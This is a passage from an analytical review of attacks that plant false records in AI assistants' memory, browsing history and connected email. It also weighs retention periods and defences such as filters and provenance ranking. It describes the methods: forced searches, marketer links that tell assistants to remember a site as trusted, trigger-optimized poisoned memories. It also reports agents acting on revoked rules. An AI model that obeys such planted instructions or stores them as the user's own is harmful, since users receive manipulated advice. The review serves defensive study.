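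Retrieval is harder to predict. Someone who opens 50 pages a day adds about 18,000 entries a year, six times the largest memory that Zang and colleagues tested. But a page can force many visits, whereas each of these experiments planted its text only once per attempt. Competition also depends mostly on how many genuine records concern the same subject. The knitter in the earlier example had never looked up the investment firm, so three planted searches for it would compete with few genuine records, however long her history was.

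Planted facts may influence the assistant less at the use stage than false memories do. A false memory can state outright that the user prefers a brand, but three visits to the brand's website only suggest it. The assistant has to infer the preference and may instead treat the visits as idle curiosity. A system that turns browsing into memories, as Firefox's Smart Window does, could infer the preference in advance and store it, which would make it more like the false memories in these experiments.

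The closest test of a false history comes from *APeB* (2026), a personalization benchmark. It replaced shoppers' records with those of other people and asked three models which product each shopper had bought. The models did about as well with a stranger's history as with none, and considerably better with the real one, so assistants do use real records. But *APeB* measured only how often the models identified the real purchase, not whether a false history could steer them toward a product an attacker had chosen. A random stranger's records are also much less suited to steering a model than records planted for that purpose.

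Other benchmarks have suitable data for these experiments but no reported attack. *PersonaTrail* (2026) has AI agents browse websites as invented people, then tests whether an assistant can use the resulting histories to personalize its work. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) scatters clues about 100 invented people across 18,261 short records from mobile apps, about 183 per person. Researchers could adapt either benchmark by adding false records.

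Benchmarks of memory poisoning test attacks on the memory that agents keep for themselves, rather than on browsing history. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, assembled 1,227 cases covering four types of attack, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four ways false material can enter an agent's memory. No public benchmark appears to add forced searches or visits to a realistic browsing history and measure how often an assistant stores, retrieves and acts on them, so the success rate of history poisoning remains unknown.

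## What has been observed in public use

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented attempts to plant records in AI assistants come from ordinary businesses that want assistants to recommend them, and they usually target the assistant's memory. The studies and surveys of these attempts published in 2026 include no confirmed case of someone poisoning a browsing history to mislead an assistant, though one marketing technique is similar.

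### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

Many assistants accept a message through a link to their site, where the text after a question mark in the address becomes the user's message. A food blog can offer a button that opens ChatGPT with a request to summarize a recipe. The same message can also ask the assistant to remember the blog as an expert source. As with the forced searches in the Gemini attack, the assistant receives these words as the user's own. If it remembers this claim, it may read it again in later conversations.

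In February 2026, Microsoft named this practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Over 60 days, its security researchers found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. Most were instructions for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to cite it in future. The most aggressive included a whole sales pitch for the assistant to save. Every case involved a real company, and one of them sold security products.

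The researchers found the prompts while reviewing links in email traffic. Microsoft has published a search that customers can run on their own email for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". A search like this finds overt requests but misses prompts that praise a company without using the listed words. It also misses links behind website buttons unless someone emails them. More than 31 companies therefore probably use the technique. Microsoft was counting promotional prompts, so the absence of criminals from its findings is only limited evidence that criminals aren't using the technique.

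Microsoft counted fifty different prompts, but it doesn't report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved anything. In its own demonstration, a made-up website appeared among an assistant's saved memories after a click, so the write stage worked at least once. Microsoft doesn't report testing whether such a memory changed a later recommendation, and its story of a finance chief who commits millions on poisoned advice is hypothetical. Microsoft also says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviors people had reported in Copilot no longer occurred.

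Accounts differ on what happens right after the click. Microsoft says the prompt runs automatically. Casey Markee, a search consultant writing in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, describes text that the user can edit or ignore before sending. Both accounts could be correct if they describe different assistants.

### How marketers promote the buttons

The idea had been public for months before Microsoft's study. Yesilyurt (2025), in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, called it "SEO for AI memory". SEO, or search engine optimization, means getting web pages to rank higher in search results. Yesilyurt suggested that shops promote the buttons before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when the sales began.

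Yesilyurt's evidence was a set of screenshots showing visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. These visits don't show that any assistant remembered the site, since a reader who asks for a summary may click the source link in that summary. Yesilyurt acknowledged that the method wasn't working for users of the free version of ChatGPT.

Ready-made tools have since made the technique easy to copy. WPZOOM sells a plugin for WordPress, a popular program for building websites. The plugin's default prompt describes the site as a "trusted source", so a site owner who installs it may send that claim to readers' assistants without having chosen the words. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* describes similar buttons on the websites of a security company and of a company that sells software for managing users' consent. Reflectiz, which sells a service that detects such buttons, doesn't report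 a test in which an assistant saved the claim.

Marketers disagree about whether the practice is deceptive. Search Engine Journal objected that nothing in the link told readers it would try to write to their ChatGPT memory. Markee thinks a visible prompt is closer to a bookmark, because it affects only the assistant of the person who clicks. That defense is fair for a button labeled "Remember this site" but weaker for one labeled "Summarize", because someone who wants a summary may never read the rest of the prompt.

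Markee reports that people clicked the AI buttons on one well-known food blog 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for summaries. Visits to the blog from ChatGPT rose from 232 over five months to 1,835 over the same months a year later. But the blog had also added written summaries to some pages, and more people were using ChatGPT, so the increase can't be attributed to saved memories. Markee found no evidence that the buttons increase citations by AI systems at scale.

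### A marketer's words in the search log

One of Yesilyurt's sample links opens Google's AI Mode instead of a chatbot. It runs a Google search containing instructions to summarize an article and then remember Yesilyurt's site as an authoritative source. If the reader is signed in and has search history turned on, Google would normally save that text as one of the reader's searches, which would put the planted instruction in their activity log.

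This is the commercial practice closest to history poisoning. It differs from Tenable's attack because the reader chooses to click, although a marketer wrote the search. The link Konovalenko described in 2008 also needed one click.

Yesilyurt published the sample on June 29, 2025, almost four weeks before Google told Tenable how it had fixed the planted-search flaw. During that time, a marketer was offering links that could put instructions into a log Gemini might read and follow. The links probably had little effect, because the experimental feature probably had few users. Yesilyurt's sample was also long and included a full web address, so it might not have got past Gemini's limits on length and characters.

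Microsoft's published search would not find this kind of link because it looks for the names of assistants in the link's domain, and AI Mode runs on Google's ordinary search address.

### Prompt injection on the open web

Surveys of the open web show how often site owners write instructions for AI systems, but they provide little evidence about stored context. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and some smaller collections, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Most were meant to disrupt AI systems, identify them or stop them from reusing a site's content. None of the survey's six categories of purpose covers writing to memory or history.

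About 1,500 injections were meant to improve a reputation or promote something. One website had 540 pages with the same message describing the page as the authoritative source on its subject, with a request to cite it in all discussions. An assistant that saved this request might follow it later, but the researchers tested only immediate effects.

Browsers save page titles in their history, but only eight of the injections were in titles. More than half were in response headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that the history leaves out. An assistant that reads a list of visited titles and addresses would therefore encounter very few of the injections.

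The researchers tested 100 of the prompts on 13 models that were summarizing web pages. The models followed 3.9 percent of the injected instructions when they received a page as plain text, but only 0.2 percent when they received the server's raw response. Part of the difference arose because many raw responses were too long for some models to process. The raw response also contains signs that the page's owner had hidden the text. A saved copy of a page may lose those signs, so an old injection could be harder to recognize when an assistant retrieves it from history.

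Google published a similar survey, *AI threats in the wild*, in April 2026. The number of malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't give the underlying counts. Google found mostly simple experiments and pranks, with some attempts at search promotion, and reported nothing about memory or browsing history.

In *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, described 12 cases. In one, criminals built a phishing site that imitated a betting company and told AI systems that the site was the only trusted source. Microsoft found the same kind of claim in memory prompts, but Unit 42 doesn't report that any assistant stored this one.

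These surveys could easily have missed attempts to poison stored context. Google and Khodayari et al. searched for familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A polite request to remember a website might not have matched, and planted facts would not have, because they contain no instruction. Both surveys also relied mainly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that leaves out most social media.

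### Brands planted in a connected inbox

The best public test of planted facts on a live product is *Your Inbox Might Be the Next AI Search Signal* by Sussman, Tandoh and Dombrowski (2026). They tested whether messages in a person's Gmail account could change which brands Google's AI Mode recommended. All three work for iPullRank, a search marketing company that benefits if businesses believe they need help getting AI systems to recommend them.

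The team used a new account connected to Personal Intelligence, a new account without the connection as a control, and Sussman's own long-used account. They gave the connected new account short emails recommending certain brands and added photos of other brands to its Google Photos library. They then asked all three accounts six kinds of question about each of eight categories, such as running shoes and banks, and collected 1,922 answers between March 30 and April 15, 2026.

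After the team planted the material, the share of answers that mentioned a planted brand rose from 23.9 to 66.8 percent in the connected account. In the control account, it fell from 21.9 to 18.9 percent. The researchers subtracted the change in the control account from the change in the connected one, to allow for ordinary shifts in AI Mode's answers:

(66.8 − 23.9) − (18.9 − 21.9) = 45.9 percentage points

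The two accounts gave similar results before the planting and different results afterwards, which makes it more likely that the planted material caused the change. The planted brands also moved up the lists, appearing among the first three recommendations in 24.9 percent of answers, up from 4.5 percent.

The researchers also planted emails recommending companies that didn't exist. AI Mode mentioned these in 35.7 percent of the relevant answers, compared with 55.8 percent for real brands planted by email. This is the strongest evidence in the test, because AI Mode could hardly have found the fictional brands on the web. The combined figure for all email brands was 53.6 percent, close to that for real brands alone, which suggests the fictional brands were tested in far fewer answers, but the team doesn't give the number.

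The main weakness is that only one account received the planted material. The researchers call the increase statistically significant, but hundreds of answers from one account don't measure how much the effect varies between people. The account was also new, so AI Mode had almost nothing else to draw on. Planting emails in Sussman's own account would have been a better test of what happens in a full inbox, but the researchers didn't do this. Repeated questions may also have affected the results, because AI Mode can tailor answers to earlier searches and the team doesn't report clearing them.

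The academic paper *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) distinguishes how a biased claim reaches an assistant's memory from how the instruction that makes the assistant keep it arrives. This distinction helps compare this test with Microsoft's cases. A "Summarize with AI" link has to deliver both the claim and the instruction. The emails had to deliver only the claim, because Gmail, like a browser's history, stores records without a model deciding whether to keep them.

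Browsing history may not have as large an effect as email, because a visit to a page is only indirect evidence of a preference. Photos are also indirect evidence, and they had much less effect than emails, with brands planted in photos appearing in 10.5 percent of answers. Sussman and colleagues list search history among the sources they want to test next.

### The search for a real case of history poisoning

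Websites have inserted false entries into browser histories for commercial gain, but these entries were meant to mislead people rather than AI assistants. Google's *A reminder about manipulative or deceptive behavior* (2013) described sites that added a page to the visitor's history. Visitors who pressed the back button to return to their search results landed on a page of advertisements instead. Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026) reported a rise in this behavior and made it an explicit violation of Google's rules.

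According to The Next Web (2026), a script on the page adds the entries through a standard browser function. The entries go into the back button's list, which belongs to a single tab and is separate from the saved history an assistant might search. Neither Google nor The Next Web says whether the false entries also reach the saved history. A page can use this function only to add addresses on its own site, so a knitting site couldn't use it to add visits to an investment firm's site.

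Confirming a case of history poisoning would require evidence that a page created a record, that an assistant later retrieved it, and that the answer would have been different without it. Few people could collect all three. The user sees the answer but may not remember a page from weeks earlier. The page's owner knows what the page's script did but can't see the answer. The assistant's maker may have the answer and the record it drew on, but no copy of the page that created the record.

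The harm may also look like an ordinary mistake. Someone who gets a poor hotel recommendation has little reason to suspect an attack, especially since assistants also make poor recommendations when no one has attacked them. Microsoft could find the 50 prompts because the companies had written their requests openly in the links, but a planted fact contains no request to look for.

A large campaign would be easier to detect than an attack on a few people, because Google could look for thousands of accounts that ran the same unusual search within seconds of loading the same page. No such campaign has been reported. This is modest evidence against a large campaign through Google Search, but weak evidence against small ones or attacks on histories stored only on users' devices. Advertisers also have simpler options than forging a visit. A company that wants an assistant to know its name can send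 the user an email or put a button on its website.

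## How long stored context lasts and what expiry changes

An assistant can no longer act on a false record once every store has deleted it. How soon that happens depends on the product. Google deletes some Gemini chats after 72 hours, while OpenAI keeps a saved ChatGPT memory until the user removes it.

### Retention periods in late 2026

The periods in this table come from Google's *Check or delete your Chrome browsing history*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* and the help pages for Google's activity log.

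| Store | Retention period | Expires by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's own history | 90 days | Yes |
| Google's search log | 18 months for newer accounts; users can choose 3, 18 or 36 months, or no limit | Not on some older accounts |
| Gemini chats | 18 months; users can choose 3 or 36 months, or no limit | Yes |
| Temporary Gemini chats | 72 hours | Yes |
| Instructions saved in Gemini | Until the user deletes them | No |
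| ChatGPT chats | Until the user deletes them | No |
| ChatGPT saved memories | Until the user deletes them | No |
| Details ChatGPT draws from past chats | No fixed period; ChatGPT may revise them | No |

How long Google keeps searches can depend on when the account was opened. Engadget reported in 2020 that Google would start deleting new users' history after 18 months by default but wouldn't change existing users' settings. Someone who opened an account in 2010 and never chose a deletion period may still have every search since then in the log. When Google moves an account to Search Services History, it keeps the existing on or off setting for saving history. Google's help page mentions no new expiry date for old accounts.

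Turning a feature off doesn't delete the data it stored. After a user turns off Search Services History, Google can still use past searches until the user or automatic deletion removes them. Turning off ChatGPT's memory leaves the chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. A user who notices something odd and turns memory off for a month could get the false memory back when they turn it on again.

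Some of the longest retention periods matter for privacy but hardly for history poisoning. Google keeps search data for up to four years if it has used the data for AI training, and Gemini chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them. It disconnects both from the user's account, so an assistant shouldn't retrieve them as facts about that person. Google also says that deleted data generally takes about two months to leave its storage systems and can stay in backups for up to six months, but that it aims to remove the data from view immediately and stop using it for personalization.

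According to Google's *Automatically delete Chrome data from devices*, an organization's administrators can have Chrome delete browsing history sooner than the usual 90 days, but they have to turn off synchronization first.

### One relevant moment is enough

An attacker needs only one later conversation in which the assistant retrieves the false record and acts on it, so a record that lasts longer gives the attacker more chances.

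Take the knitting page whose planted search tells assistants to recommend a certain shop. Suppose the user asks for shopping advice every two weeks, and each time there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant retrieves the record and follows it. After *n* requests, the chance that the attack has worked at least once is:

P = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

| How long the record lasts | Relevant requests | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
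|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 or 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 30 days | 2 | 19% | 0.2 |
| 90 days | 6 | 47% | 0.6 |
| 18 months | 39 | 98% | 3.9 |
| 36 months | 78 | Over 99.9% | 7.8 |

(The user has an even chance of asking in any given week, so the figure for seven days is half of 10 percent.)

On these numbers, a user who changes Google's automatic deletion from 18 months to three roughly halves the attacker's chance. Choosing 18 months instead of 36 makes almost no difference to an attacker who needs only one success, such as a single payment to a fake company. But it halves the number of successes, which matters to a shop that wants to be recommended every time.

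The calculation assumes that the chance stays at 10 percent and that the outcome of one request doesn't affect the next. Real outcomes are probably linked, because an assistant that ignores a record once is likely to ignore it again. If half of planted records never worked and the other half worked 20 percent of the time, the average would still be 10 percent, but only about half of the records would have succeeded after 18 months, however often users asked.

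The planted search may also have less effect over time, because the user's genuine searches for other shops compete with it for a place in the model's input. If this competition halved the chance of success after every six requests, the figure for 18 months would fall from 98 percent to about 71 percent. Keeping the record forever would then add less than one percentage point.

How much dilution happens depends on the record. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that ties a false memory to a trigger, a short phrase that looks like a name. (Their paper is separate from the benchmark of the same name by Gao and colleagues.) They put one poisoned record among 1,000 to 7,000 genuine ones. When a request contained the trigger, the system ranked the poisoned record first more than 95 percent of the time, even in the largest memory. A rare name matches few other records,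 but the user would seldom type it, so the attacker might have to hide it in another page that the assistant reads.

The chance that a planted record will influence an assistant can also rise with time, because companies keep giving assistants access to more data. A search that a page planted in 2024 couldn't influence Gemini until Google connected it to the search log in March 2025. If an account's history never expires, a record can outlast several generations of assistants and become useful to an attacker only when a new feature reads it.

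A long delay also makes it harder for the user to find the cause. Suppose the assistant recommends the shop four months after the visit to the knitting page. By then Chrome has dropped the visit from its history, but Google's log may keep the planted search for another 14 months. The user could find a search they don't remember making, but Chrome would no longer show which page they had open at the time.

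### Copies and summaries that outlast the record

Deleting the original record may not end its effect, because the assistant may have copied or summarized it. OpenAI stores a saved memory separately from the chat it came from, so deleting the chat leaves the memory in place. To remove a piece of information from ChatGPT, the user has to delete both and check archived chats, uploaded files, connected apps and the memory summary.

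Users can't easily confirm through ChatGPT's controls that no stored context remains. The memory summary may not include everything ChatGPT can use, and the list of sources under an answer may leave out some of what shaped it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the information but doesn't delete the original source.

When a user asks Gemini in Chrome to find a page they visited earlier, Gemini collects the relevant addresses from their browsing history. If the user has left activity saving on, Google also stores information from websites they visit with Gemini in Chrome in their Gemini activity. An address that Chrome deletes after 90 days could therefore remain in a Gemini chat for up to 18 months.

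Retention periods can also run one after another. Suppose Gemini retrieves a planted search just before Google deletes it from an 18-month log, and repeats its content in a chat. The chat is then kept for another 18 months, so the false information can last almost three years without anyone planting it again. If the user asks Gemini to remember that answer, the information can last indefinitely.

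Even when a user deletes the right item, the change may take time to reach the assistant. Google warns that deleting an email or photo from a connected app may not affect Gemini for days. That delay matters little if the record has been stored for a year, but a user who tests the assistant right after deleting an email could wrongly conclude that the information came from somewhere else.

Summaries can also make a false record seem more certain, as Lin and colleagues warn. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the hypothetical example of a user who likes mildly spicy food but whose memory, after repeated summaries, says they love very spicy food. The same process could turn three planted searches about an investment firm into a note that the user is interested in the firm, and later that they plan to invest in it. If the searches had expired by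 then, nobody could check the note against them.

According to *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), the survey by Lin and colleagues identified incomplete deletion as a source of leftover content in agents' memories. Lin and colleagues say that verifying an agent has forgotten something is an open problem. A system can at least keep a link from each summary to the records behind it. Clearing the browsing history deleted the associated memories in Atlas, but doesn't delete them in Smart Window.

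A link between a memory and its source is easiest to use when the memory has only one source. If a note about the user's taste in hotels is based on 40 searches and one of them was false, deleting the whole note loses what the other 39 contributed. The system would have to rewrite the note without the false search, which it can do only if it still has the other searches.

### Revoked records that still come back

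When a new fact contradicts a stored one, some memory systems mark the old fact as no longer valid but keep it, so that people can later check which facts the system treated as valid on a given date. Shen and colleagues call this "soft revocation" and tested whether the mark stops an agent from using the old fact.

The researchers used five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. Each of the nine scenarios had an old rule that permitted something harmful and a new rule that forbade it. In one, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release. They stored both rules, asked an ordinary question about the subject, and gave the retrieved text to an agent that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran each scenario ten times on each of nine models.

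When the researchers marked the old rule as revoked themselves, Graphiti with its normal settings and mem0 with its expiry filter off both still returned it in all 81 combinations of scenario and model. With the filter on, as it is by default, mem0 withheld the old rule. Langmem and cognee had deleted it.

Graphiti and the altered mem0 also ranked the old rule above the new one every time. Shen and colleagues suggest that old rules tended to use more absolute wording, which similarity search favors. The agent received only the text of the rules, without their dates or the revocation mark, and took the unsafe action in 43.1 percent of 1,620 trials. The agent never took the unsafe action when a filter removed revoked records before it read them.

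Telling the agent to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2 percent, because nothing in the text showed which rule was outdated. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Even within the study's middle tier of cheaper, faster models, Gemini 2.5 Flash took the unsafe action in 60 percent of trials and Grok-4-Fast in 15 percent.

The systems did worse when they had to detect a revocation from plain text stating that a new rule had replaced an old one. Across nine scenarios, mem0, langmem and cognee never recorded the revocation, while Graphiti recorded it in four and Zep in six. However, Zep didn't pass the revocation mark to the program using it. Similarly, a user who corrects an assistant by saying "I was never interested in that investment firm" may add a second memory without disabling the first.

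The study had no attacker, and its stores were very small. Each scenario supplied two rules and at most two other facts, while most of the systems could return ten records, so other records probably did little to crowd out the revoked one. The 43.1 percent therefore measures what agents do with a revoked record they have retrieved, and doesn't show how often an assistant would find one among thousands. The finding about the filter is more general: an expiry date protects the user only if the system checks it each time it reads the memory.

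Such a check also needs reliable dates. An early version of the researchers' protective program guessed which of two conflicting rules was newer from the order of the search results. On a system that supplied no dates, it removed the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from zero to 100 percent. If the later version can't tell which rule is newer, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

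### Decay by formula

Instead of deleting every record at a fixed age, a system can lower its score gradually. Lam and colleagues include this in SSGM, short for Stability and Safety-Governed Memory, a proposed design for controlling what an agent writes to memory and reads from it. They take the formula from a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues. It uses a Weibull function, a curve whose shape the designer can adjust:

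w(t) = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here *t* is the time since the system last successfully retrieved the record, and *w* is a score that starts at 1 and falls toward 0. The scale η sets how slowly the score falls, and κ sets the shape of the curve. The score drops quickly at first and then slowly when κ is below 1, but stays high for a while and then drops steeply when κ is above 1. SSGM deletes or archives a record when its score falls below a chosen threshold.

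Here are some invented settings, with η at 90 days and a threshold of 0.2:

| κ | Score after 45 days | After 90 days | After 180 days | Falls below 0.2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 233 days |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 145 days |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 114 days |

If the system uses the score only to decide when to remove a record, the formula works like a fixed retention period that restarts at each retrieval. The shape of the curve matters further only if the score also affects which records the system prioritizes.

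Restarting the clock at each retrieval helps the attacker. In the setting with a 145-day limit, if a user asks about shopping every two weeks and the assistant retrieves the planted record for half of these requests, the record expires only after the assistant fails to retrieve it about ten times in a row. The chance of that happening over the next ten requests is about one in a thousand. A retrieval restarts the clock even if the assistant doesn't follow the planted instruction, so an attack that keeps failing can stay in memory. The same rule could delete a note about the user's penicillin allergy after five months without a medical question.

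Lam and colleagues start the clock at the last successful retrieval in their formula, but at the "last valid use" in their rule for reading from memory, and they don't define a valid use. If it meant a use that the user had confirmed, turning up in searches wouldn't be enough to restart a poisoned record's clock.

Some products, such as Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan, measure a chat's retention period from its most recent activity, which includes opening the chat. Organizations can set a period as short as 30 days, but a chat that someone opens every few weeks will never reach that limit. This makes sense for people who are still using a chat, but it would be a poor rule for a memory that the assistant retrieves by itself.

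SSGM also keeps a permanent log of the agent's original observations and periodically uses it to correct the working memory. This should limit the drift that comes from repeated summaries. But if the log contains a planted record, a correction could bring the record back after the working memory had dropped it. A designer who wants both features would need a way to mark log entries that the system must not restore.

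SSGM is a theoretical design. Lam and colleagues propose three hypotheses for other researchers to test, but none of them isolates the effect of decay.

### A test of forgetting

Wang and colleagues tested whether a poisoned memory survives as an agent maintains its memory. They planted the memory, had the agent hold 10 to 40 rounds of ordinary conversation, and then measured how often a request containing the trigger produced the attacker's answer and how often the agent answered ordinary questions correctly. They repeated the test with three kinds of maintenance: consolidation, which merges and summarizes memories; updating, which replaces old versions; and forgetting, which removes memories.

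| Maintenance | Attack success after 10 rounds | After 40 rounds | Ordinary accuracy after 10 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 96% | 92% | 93% | 81% |
| Updating | 96% | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| Forgetting | 95% | 90% | 94% | 86% |

Forgetting reduced the attack's success by five percentage points and ordinary accuracy by eight, so it did more damage to useful memories than to the poisoned one. Wang and colleagues explain that an attacker can word a memory to seem important, so a system that removes unimportant items first will keep it. Updating rarely replaced the poisoned memory because few genuine memories resembled it.

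These results are evidence against forgetting rules that judge importance from the text, but they are much weaker evidence about deletion by age. The test's forty rounds of conversation could fit into one afternoon, and it didn't include a rule that deletes every memory after 90 days. Such a rule would have removed the poisoned memory however important it sounded, along with every genuine memory of the same age.

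The attack was also unusually durable because Wang and colleagues had optimized the trigger so that the system would store it unchanged and retrieve it easily, and every test request contained it. A planted fact with no trigger might fade faster.

### How much to rely on expiry

Expiry does not stop an attack that works on the day it arrives. In Tenable's demonstration, the planted searches took effect when the user said hello. An attacker can also time a planted memory to be used before it expires. Yesilyurt advised shops to promote their memory buttons shortly before Black Friday, and a memory that lasted only a few weeks would still be there for the sales.

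Repeated planting can make up for a short retention period. If the user opens the knitting page every week, and each visit plants the search again, a seven-day limit has no effect. If they open it once a month, the planted search is in the log for about seven days in 30. About nine of the 39 relevant requests in 18 months would fall in those periods, which would lower the attacker's chance of success from 98 percent to 61 percent. The limit helps most when the user visits a hostile page once, or when a legitimate site removes the attacker's script.

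Short retention periods also have a drawback for users, who connect an assistant to their history because they want it to remember things like a hotel from two summers ago. Lam and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alqithami in which agents that forgot within a fixed budget used less computing power without becoming less useful. That result is more encouraging than the fall in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found. The results may differ because of how well each system chose what to forget, and an attacker can try to influence that choice.

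Deletion can also remove evidence. If Google deletes the planted search from its log after three months but a summary based on it remains in the assistant's memory, the user can no longer trace the false information to its source. In that case, keeping the log for a shorter time makes the problem worse. It would be safer for every summary to expire no later than the records it is based on, unless the user confirms the summary.

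Many of these objections apply to a single short expiry period for everything. An assistant could instead use short periods only for unconfirmed items, those it inferred from browsing or took from outside text. A note that the user seems interested in an investment firm might last 30 days, while an allergy that the user typed in and confirmed would stay until they removed it. In the shopping example, a 30-day limit would reduce the attacker's chance from 98 percent to 19 percent. The system would have to count the 30 days from when it first stored the item, so that retrieving it couldn't extend them. It could also keep the original expiry date when the same unconfirmed claim came in again, though an attacker could get around this by rewording the claim.

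None of the studies described here tested such an arrangement, and it depends on whether the system can identify which items came from the user. Google's log records a forced search as the user's own, so a rule that treats everything in the log as trusted would keep that search for the longer period. Confirmation also has to be specific, because a user can confirm a memory only if the assistant shows the exact sentence it would save and asks about nothing else. When Rehberger typed "yes" to a question about Einstein, Gemini treated it as permission to save false facts about Rehberger.

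## Defences tested and defences proved

Developers disagree about where to stop a planted record. Some train the model to resist suspicious text and filter out such text before the model reads it. Others assume the model will sometimes treat a false record as true, so they limit what an untrusted record can influence.

Training is especially useful for browsing history because it can work even when records are mislabelled. A well-trained model may refuse to follow a search query that reads like an instruction, even if the log attributes it to the user.

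*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results for some models. It uses Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a hostile email plants an instruction in an assistant's memory and a later request about a sensitive subject, such as health or money, triggers it. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the user's message to the attacker. With no added defence, the attack never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 with any of four kinds of memory, but it succeeded against Kimi K2.5 in 80 percent of cases with two of them.

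However, each figure comes from only about 20 cases, so a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to 14 percent. The benchmark also covers only one kind of harm. In *Hidden in Memory*, the same Claude model stored 64 percent of the false memories meant to influence conversation. A model that has learned to refuse theft may still store a false claim that the user likes a certain airline, because the claim looks less suspicious.

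Restriction doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is, because a program outside the model can check where a value came from before a payment goes through. The check also protects people whose assistant runs on a weaker model. But it needs a correct label for each record, and a forced search doesn't have one.

### False statements with nothing to detect

Karunanidhi (2026) tested a filter and a provenance rule against plain false statements in *Utility Under Attack*. Both defences are part of Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, so the poor results are somewhat more credible.

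The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answers to questions in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a plausible false answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it as fact. In one, the user asks how many Spotify playlists they have and the assistant replies 15, when the true number is 20. These 360 false memories were 1.2 percent of the collection, but they reduced the share of correct answers from 85 to 30 percent.

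Aegis screens each memory before storing it. It checks the format, looks for passwords and other sensitive data, applies rules to spot injected instructions, and can use a language model to judge the text. In a separate test, the full filter caught 83 percent of indirect prompt injections, although most of these contained text resembling a password, which the check for sensitive data could catch alone. The filter stopped none of the 360 false memories.

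(The paper's summary pairs the 83 percent with a false alarm rate of 1.5 percent on harmless text that contains suspicious words. That rate belongs to the version without the language model. The full filter's rate was 3.5 percent.)

A better filter would probably have failed too, because nothing in the sentence about 15 playlists shows that it is false. To catch the error, the filter would need access to the correct number, which would make the memory unnecessary. Similarly, nothing in three searches about an investment firm would show that they had been planted.

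The attacker in this test had a large advantage because they knew each question and its true answer and could reuse the question's wording. The owner of a knitting site would rarely know that much. But the attacker wrote each false memory once and never revised it to improve its ranking.

### Ranking by provenance

Aegis also lowers the rank of memories that came from untrusted channels, such as web pages. Without its minor terms, the score is:

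score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

Similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question. Trust is 0 for an untrusted memory and 0.7 for one from the user's own conversations. An untrusted memory therefore outranks a trusted one only if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ.

| Setting | wₛ | wₜ | Similarity advantage needed | Correct answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
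| No provenance | Not reported | 0 | None | 30.0% |
| Original | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 31.7% |
| Stronger | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.544 | 47.5% |

The false memories had an advantage of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, so the original setting, Aegis's default, made no measurable difference.

The stronger setting helped by making untrusted memories very hard to retrieve. A trusted memory with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.47, and an untrusted memory would need a similarity of 1.04, above the maximum of 1, to match it. To measure the drawback of this setting, Karunanidhi removed the false memories and marked the genuine answers as untrusted. The share of correct answers fell from 86 to 4 percent, and the system retrieved none of the genuine evidence, but the assistant said it didn't know in 96 percent of its answers.

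Even with the stronger setting, false memories made up 8.8 percent of the text the model read in the main test, down from 20 percent. False memories worded to match a question sometimes got past a penalty that completely excluded genuine ones.

This is a serious problem for browsing history, where almost every entry contains a page title and web address written by a stranger. If an assistant marks every entry as untrusted, the user may be unable to find last week's recipe, but if it marks every entry as the user's own, it fully trusts forced visits too.

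Karunanidhi suggests a quota instead, which would restrict untrusted records to a limited share of the model's input. Genuine entries would remain available, but planted ones could still fill that share. Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested this.

### The cost in ordinary use

Most of what an assistant reads is harmless, so a defence that removes too much could do more damage than the attacks it prevents. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences on five long conversations that contained no attack. One filtered for suspicious phrases, and another checked provenance. The other two used a language model, one to screen each message before storage and the other, which Bhowmik calls a "reranker", to judge each memory when the assistant retrieved it. The assistant answered 255 questions in each of three runs.

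| Defense | Harmless items removed | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | None | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Provenance check | None | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Screening before storage | 0.4% of messages | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 2.2% of memories judged | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories judged | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

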